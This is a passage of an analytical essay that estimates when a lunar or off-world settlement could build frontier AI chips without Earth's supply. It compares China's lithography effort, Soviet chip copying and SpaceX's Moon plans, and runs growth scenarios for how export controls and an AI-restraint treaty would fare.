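Accelerators also get past export controls. The November rule cites a high risk of illegal diversion through Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). It now requires licences for advanced chips sent to those countries, except to qualifying American-owned buyers. House Democrats have asked for records about a Singapore diversion investigation involving Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip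 Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Chinese companies can use accelerators without smuggling them by renting them abroad. The November rule against this came four years after the first country-wide controls. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already selling large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on future supplies.

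### Did the controls buy time?

Reuters' sources inside the Chinese effort said that export restrictions had slowed it for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Huawei's small output compared with Nvidia's supports their account, as does its reliance on TSMC dies. A company with an adequate domestic supplier would hardly have needed to stockpile millions of those dies.

The opposing view is that the controls created a market for Chinese tools. A fab that could buy from ASML had little reason to risk its production on an inferior local machine. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no manufacturer had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its fab. By September 2025, SMIC was testing one. Nvidia has lost its Chinese market, partly because Beijing told companies not to buy some of the chips that Washington allowed. Huawei expected about $12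 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026.

The controls have slowed China, but they have also made future controls weaker. China wanted its own lithography machines long before 2018, as SMEE's history shows, so the controls did not create that ambition. They did make Chinese fabs willing to help SMEE, which had lacked such partners for most of two decades. But China's loss of computing is large and already visible, while most of the independence it might gain is still years away.

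A government that threatens to withhold parts from a settlement gives it a reason to build its own, and each restriction short of a complete embargo gives it time to do so.

### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union faced similar controls for four decades. From about 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In the 1960s Soviet leaders built a microelectronics centre at Zelenograd, near Moscow, and increasingly chose to copy American chips. Spies supplied designs, and front companies bought restricted machines.

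The Soviet Union copied American chips successfully but never caught up with them. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes a 1985 CIA study that found Soviet versions of Intel and Motorola processors arriving about five years after the originals. The Soviets could steal a design more easily than the skill to manufacture it with a good yield, and they had no large consumer market to pay for constant improvement. China has that market and sells electronics to the whole world, which makes it a much stronger competitor.

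A chipmaker that copies the frontier with a constant five-year lag never catches up while the frontier keeps moving. If an agreement on Earth halted progress at the frontier, a copier that kept going would catch up in about five years. An off-world settlement not bound by a long halt might therefore catch up without innovating.

### How a settlement's position would differ

| | China | An early settlement |
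| --- | --- | --- |
| People | Thousands of engineers on the EUV effort alone | Perhaps a few thousand residents in total, plus robots |
| Tools from before an embargo | About 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024 | Whatever it had imported |
| Foreign expertise | Recruits from ASML and TSMC | Experts willing to move, or to advise by radio |
| Second-hand parts | Auctions, intermediaries, old machines to dismantle | None within reach |
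| Other goods | Trade with most of the world | Deliveries by rocket, which the same embargo might stop |
| Customers | The world's largest electronics industry | Mainly itself |

Trade may be the most important difference between China and an off-world settlement. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist for the main types of DUV lithography, according to AI Futures Project, so Chinese fabs import nearly all of it. Photoresist spoils too quickly to stockpile for long. China has never had to run a fab without foreign chemicals, so its progress is an upper limit on what a settlement with the same technology could do under a full embargo.

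A settlement would have a large advantage over China because it could succeed on a much smaller scale. The small frontier fab described earlier makes 280 wafers a month, and each needs at least 20 EUV passes, for a total of at least 5,600. If speed fell in proportion to the power of the light source, a machine with Langdao Silex's 15 watts would process 7.5 wafers an hour. That is about 5,500 passes a month if it never stopped, so two such machines could serve the fab with plenty of time for repairs. They would still need the mirrors, masks and resist that China has not mastered. But a settlement that wanted independence whatever the cost would have much less need to repeat the decade of work ASML spent making EUV fast and cheap enough for its customers.

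A settlement could also start with designs and software that China had to reconstruct, if it obtained them before a dispute. An AI data centre could help the settlement's engineers diagnose faults and plan experiments, but they would still have to run each experiment on real wafers.

If China succeeds, off-world settlements might not need to build their own chipmaking machines, because a second complete chip industry on Earth would give them another seller of accelerators, tools and spare parts. An American embargo would then work only if China joined it. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would need China to be willing to refuse sales as well as limit its own AI.

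## When could a settlement build frontier compute by itself?

SpaceX's plan for industry off Earth is the most ambitious announced, but it still relies on chips from Earth. On 4 August 2026, in SpaceX's first earnings call since going public, Elon Musk told investors that robots would build factories on the Moon to make AI satellites. Wall (2026) reports in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* that these would be Starmind satellites, the type SpaceX wants to launch from Earth first. An electromagnetic launcher called a "mass driver" would launch them from the Moon without rockets.

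### What SpaceX would make on the Moon

The Moon is appealing because it has no air and weak gravity. Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX engineer who runs the rover company Astrolab, says that launching from there takes about one-twentieth as much energy as launching from Earth (Gerut 2026, *‘Pure insanity’*).

SpaceX expects to make most of each satellite's mass from lunar materials and to ship "chips and other lower mass elements from Earth", according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for investors. Musk was less definite about the chips in a June interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He said that the solar cells and radiators would be made on the Moon, and that SpaceX might bring the chips from Earth or "could conceivably make the chips on the Moon". The filing also lists advanced chips among the possible products of a future lunar economy,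 but SpaceX declines to estimate the size of that economy, partly because its timing is so uncertain.

Rough arithmetic shows why SpaceX has little reason to make chips there soon. The company is aiming for 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite, and Musk describes a terawatt of computing as a billion large chips using a kilowatt each. If each chip and its memory weighed 2.5 grams, about the same as the bare silicon for an H100, the yearly imports would be:

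| Computing launched each year | Mass of satellites, tonnes | Mass of bare chips, tonnes | Starship landings for the chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 terawatt | 10 million | 2,500 | 25 |
| 1,000 terawatts | 10 billion | 2.5 million | 25,000 |

At a terawatt a year, a lunar fab would save SpaceX 25 landings. The second row shows Musk's eventual goal, which would require building satellites with a total mass of about five times the world's steel output each year. Landing the chips for those satellites on the Moon would mean launching about 10 million tonnes to orbit, at four kilograms launched for each kilogram landed, which is all the launch capacity Musk ultimately hopes to have. SpaceX would have a strong commercial reason to make chips on the Moon only near that scale.

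SpaceX lists AI chips, launch capacity and power as the three constraints on computing in orbit. For now, its solution to a shortage of chips is Terafab, in Texas.

### Musk's timetables

In January 2025 Musk called the Moon "a distraction" from Mars, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon before Mars*. Thirteen months later he announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon. He thought the lunar city might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for one on Mars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026).

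According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*, Musk had recently promised to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and a crew in 2028. The first flights are now "about 5 to 7 years" away. In 2017 he was aiming to land cargo on Mars in 2022, so the planned first landing is further away now than it was then.

SpaceX often does deliver what Musk promises, but late. In 2011 it announced that its Falcon Heavy rocket would first fly in 2013, and the rocket flew in 2018. Ryan Westerdahl, another former SpaceX engineer, told Gerut that Musk is "usually off by a few years". That fits his record with rockets, but it may be too optimistic for a lunar factory, which needs dozens of inventions to work together. SpaceX has warned investors that its plans for lunar industry "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Reuters.

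The nearest test is an uncrewed lunar landing, which SpaceX has told investors it is targeting for March 2027, according to Countryman. Starship has made progress towards it. Kovac's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* reports that Starship deployed 20 Starlink satellites on its last flight before the August call. But a ship bound for the Moon has to refuel in orbit, and SpacePolicyOnline reports repeated delays to the refueling demonstration.

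Launch capacity is the easiest of Musk's goals to compare with history. According to SpaceX's filing, the world launched about 220 tonnes to orbit in 2012 and 2,600 in 2025, growth of 21 percent a year. In June, Musk expected Starship to reach a million tonnes a year in about three years. At the historical rate, the world would reach that level in 2056. Starship could well beat the trend, because it carries far more per flight than the rockets that set it, but meeting Musk's goal would require beating the trend by a very wide margin.

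### National bases

NASA plans a base near the Moon's south pole. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the agency wants to install power, cargo transport and communications between 2029 and 2032, and to make the base liveable for astronauts after that. Kovac gives 2032 as the completion date and says the plans include a nuclear reactor. The two accounts are consistent if 2032 is when the infrastructure will be ready and regular habitation comes later. In November NASA chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for up to $10 billion in delivery contracts over the next decade.

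China and Russia are planning the International Lunar Research Station, also near the south pole. They want a basic version by about 2035 and a larger network around the middle of the century. China's Chang'e 8 lander, due near the end of this decade, should test ways of making bricks from lunar soil.

Both bases are for research, and neither plan includes a fab. According to Gerut, NASA has committed an extra $20 billion to its base over seven years, less than the cost of one leading-edge fab on Earth. The bases could contribute regular cargo and reliable power, the first two steps towards industry.

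### Six milestones

A settlement would probably reach frontier chipmaking in roughly this order:

| Milestone | Shown so far | What must come first | Fastest comparable case on Earth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady cargo | Apollo landed a few tonnes at a time; Starship has deployed satellites | Refuelling in orbit, reliable landings | Falcon 9: 15 years from first flight to about 2,000 tonnes a year |
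| Local power and metals | Oxygen and some metals from simulated soil | Cargo, excavators, a first power station | Magnitogorsk steelworks, Soviet Union: about 3 years to first iron |
| Local solar cells | Cells from simulated soil | Purified silicon, aluminium, glass | China: about 6 years from its first large factory to being the biggest producer |
| Simple chips | Small fabs on Earth, none elsewhere | Clean building, pure chemicals, steady power | Taiwan: about a year from buying a licence to opening a pilot fab |
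| Repair of chip tools | Astronauts replace parts and circuit cards | Precision workshops, optics, sensors, experts | YMTC, China: 4 years spent replacing American tools, still unfinished |
| Frontier chips without imports | No country does this alone | Everything above, plus memory and packaging | Japan: about 10 years to lead in memory chips and lithography |

Work on the second milestone has barely begun off Earth. The best example so far is NASA's MOXIE device, which made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air between 2021 and 2023.

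The cases on Earth were fast largely because the builders could import what they lacked. American engineers designed Magnitogorsk, which the Soviet Union built on empty steppe from 1929. Taiwan licensed its first chip process from the American company RCA in 1976 and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. China's solar companies bought Western machines. Japan developed more of its own equipment, starting with a government-backed research programme in 1976, but it already had Nikon, Canon and a large chemical industry.

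These cases also show how different making good chips is from making the machines that produce them. Samsung entered the market for modern memory chips in 1983 and led it about ten years later, using mostly foreign tools. It still buys its EUV machines from ASML.

A settlement could likewise import the small frontier fab, estimated earlier at about 55 Starship loads, long before it could repair one. The best evidence of independence would therefore be a fab that had run for years without parts from Earth.

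A settlement in orbit would have to wait for materials from the Moon or asteroids, and industry analysts don't expect large-scale asteroid mining until the 2040s or later, according to DW.

### Two scenarios

The dates in this section estimate when a lunar settlement could make 100,000 H100-class chips a year and also replace all the tools and materials involved. They are calculated from stated assumptions and are not published forecasts.

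Suppose Earth lands a steady amount of equipment each year, and the settlement uses its whole industry to build more industry. The time it needs to reach a given size is

ln(1 + *g* × size needed ÷ yearly cargo) ÷ *g*

where *g* is the continuous growth rate, the natural logarithm of one plus yearly growth. The completion date is the year steady cargo begins, plus this growth time, plus some extra years to get the chips working.

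The mass of industry needed is the least certain input, because nobody knows how small a complete chip industry can be. Ten million tonnes would provide 100 tonnes of buildings and machinery for each of 100,000 workers or robots, but the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

In the first scenario, people lead the work and industry grows at historical rates. If launch mass keeps rising by 21 percent a year, the world will launch about 116,000 tonnes in 2045, and a third of that could be enough to land 10,000 tonnes on the Moon. Growth of 10 percent a year roughly matches China's industrial growth over the three decades after 1978, and South Korea's manufacturing grew by more than 15 percent a year in its fastest period. The 20 extra years allowed for chips are close to the 22 years between the start of ASML's EUV programme and its first products.

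In the second, AI and robots do most of the engineering and building. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how this might work on Earth in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. They estimate that with current physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, robots and their factories could double about once a year. Much later, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

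The lunar scenario starts with robots, because the Moon has no workforce for AI to direct. It assumes a two-year doubling time, partly because a solar-powered factory away from the poles would be idle for half of every month. Dust would also slow the work, and Matthews warns that one machine can face extreme heat and cold at the same time.

| Assumption | Human-led | Led by AI and robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
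| Start of steady cargo, with the necessary robots in the second case | 2045 (2035 to 2055) | 2035 (2030 to 2045) |
| Cargo landed each year, tonnes | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth | 10% a year (5% to 15%) | Doubles in 2 years (1 to 5) |
| Size needed, tonnes | 10 million (1 million to 100 million) | 10 million (1 million to 100 million) |
| Extra years for chips | 20 (10 to 40) | 5 (2 to 10) |
| **Central date** | **2113** | **2050** |
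| All assumptions favourable, or all unfavourable | 2064 or 2222 | 2035 or 2091 |

The extreme dates are unlikely because every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction. The 2035 date would also require Starship to land 100,000 tonnes a year by 2030, and nothing in Musk's record makes that plausible.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Assumption changed | Human-led | Led by AI and robots |
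| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2103 to 2123 | 2045 to 2060 |
| Growth | 2100 to 2145 | 2046 to 2059 |
| Size needed | 2090 to 2137 | 2044 to 2057 |
| Extra years for chips | 2103 to 2133 | 2047 to 2055 |

The date in the human-led scenario depends most on how large a complete chip industry has to be, and almost as much on the growth rate. Landing more cargo has the same effect as needing a smaller industry, so ten times as much cargo each year would bring the date forward to 2090. The date in the other scenario depends most on when it can start, which depends on when AI and robots become good enough and cargo becomes cheap enough.

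AI is closer to being ready than robots are. It already does much of the software work at the companies that develop it, and some of their research. The evidence for a robotic workforce on the Moon is thin. Wall notes that Musk gave investors no details, though he is probably counting on Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Robots need spare parts, including bearings and sensors that a settlement would struggle to make. Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive, left these out when he told Gerut that robots need only electricity and "a little bit of lubrication in the joints".

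SpaceX reports in its filing that the first part of the Colossus data centre in Memphis came online in 122 days, while a new 100-megawatt data centre normally takes about two years. The builders started with an empty factory and bought finished chips, so they were assembling products that other companies already knew how to make. An AI building a new chip industry would still have to make the manufacturing processes reliable. An advanced wafer takes about three months to finish, so engineers could see the final result and try again only about 20 times in five years. They could run many experiments at once and test some steps separately, but more intelligence would not make a wafer finish much sooner.

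Both scenarios also assume that the settlement can keep buying from Earth whatever it can't yet make, so an embargo would delay them. The target in both is a chip from 2022, so if the frontier on Earth keeps moving, a settlement that reaches the target will still be far behind.

### Would controls fail on Earth first?

An AI that could build a chip industry on the Moon could build one on Earth sooner. A large country already has workers, air, suppliers and far more than 10 million tonnes of industry, so in the second scenario it could skip the ten years of growth and need only the five years for chips. If both started in 2035, the country would finish in 2040 and the settlement in 2050. China might not need such an AI, since the earlier estimate put its commercial EUV production in the late 2030s.

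If that is right, supply leverage will probably disappear on Earth before any settlement can build frontier compute by itself, and a lunar fab would add little to the problem.

This is a strong argument about who will be able to make frontier chips first, but an agreement to restrain AI could hold even if its members knew how to build an independent fab, because inspectors would notice and other governments would respond. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would work this way, by monitoring both chips and chipmaking. If it succeeded, a settlement might be the first place where someone could make frontier chips and nobody could easily stop them.

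That reply holds only if enforcement on Earth lasts for as long as the settlement takes to grow. One large country outside the agreement would restore the original argument, and on the dates above, that country would have at least a ten-year lead over the Moon.

### Would a halt slow the settlement too?

If governments stopped AI development before AI could run an industry, the second scenario would not happen, and the settlement would grow at closer to the slower, human-led rate. The halt would make off-world chipmaking more worrying, but it would also postpone it by up to 60 years.

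But restraint might be uneven. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs but not existing models or ordinary factory robots, so a settlement could keep using both. If it had never joined the agreement, it could also continue research on its imported chips. Suppose this limited AI let the settlement's industry double every five years from 2040, with 10,000 tonnes of cargo a year and ten extra years for chips. The settlement could then build frontier compute by itself in about 2086, 27 years earlier than in the human-led case.

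Someone might also send a very capable AI to the settlement by radio before the halt began. The settlement would then have much of what it needed for the faster scenario, if it had enough accelerators to run the model and enough robots to carry out its plans.

However, an AI able to direct the construction of an entire chip industry might already be the kind of system the halt was meant to prevent. The settlement could run it on imported accelerators from the first day, decades before it had a fab. A fab would increase and prolong the danger by letting the settlement replace failed chips and run many more copies of the AI. To prevent the danger entirely, governments would have to control the models and accelerators that leave Earth, whatever happened to lunar industry.

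Finally, a slow-growing settlement could still build frontier compute by itself if the halt lasted long enough. The most favourable human-led date is 2064, so a halt that began in 2030 would end too soon if it lasted 20 years, but might not if it lasted 50.

Earth would have plenty of warning if a settlement became self-sufficient slowly. In the human-led scenario, the settlement's industry would have 62 percent of its final mass five years before it stopped growing, and the settlement would then spend another 20 years learning to make the chips. Governments could withhold parts throughout that time. In the faster scenario, the industry would have only 15 percent of its final mass five years before it stopped growing, and the settlement would be making the chips five years after growth ended. A government that waited for a large lunar industry before restricting exports would lose much of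 the time it had to act.
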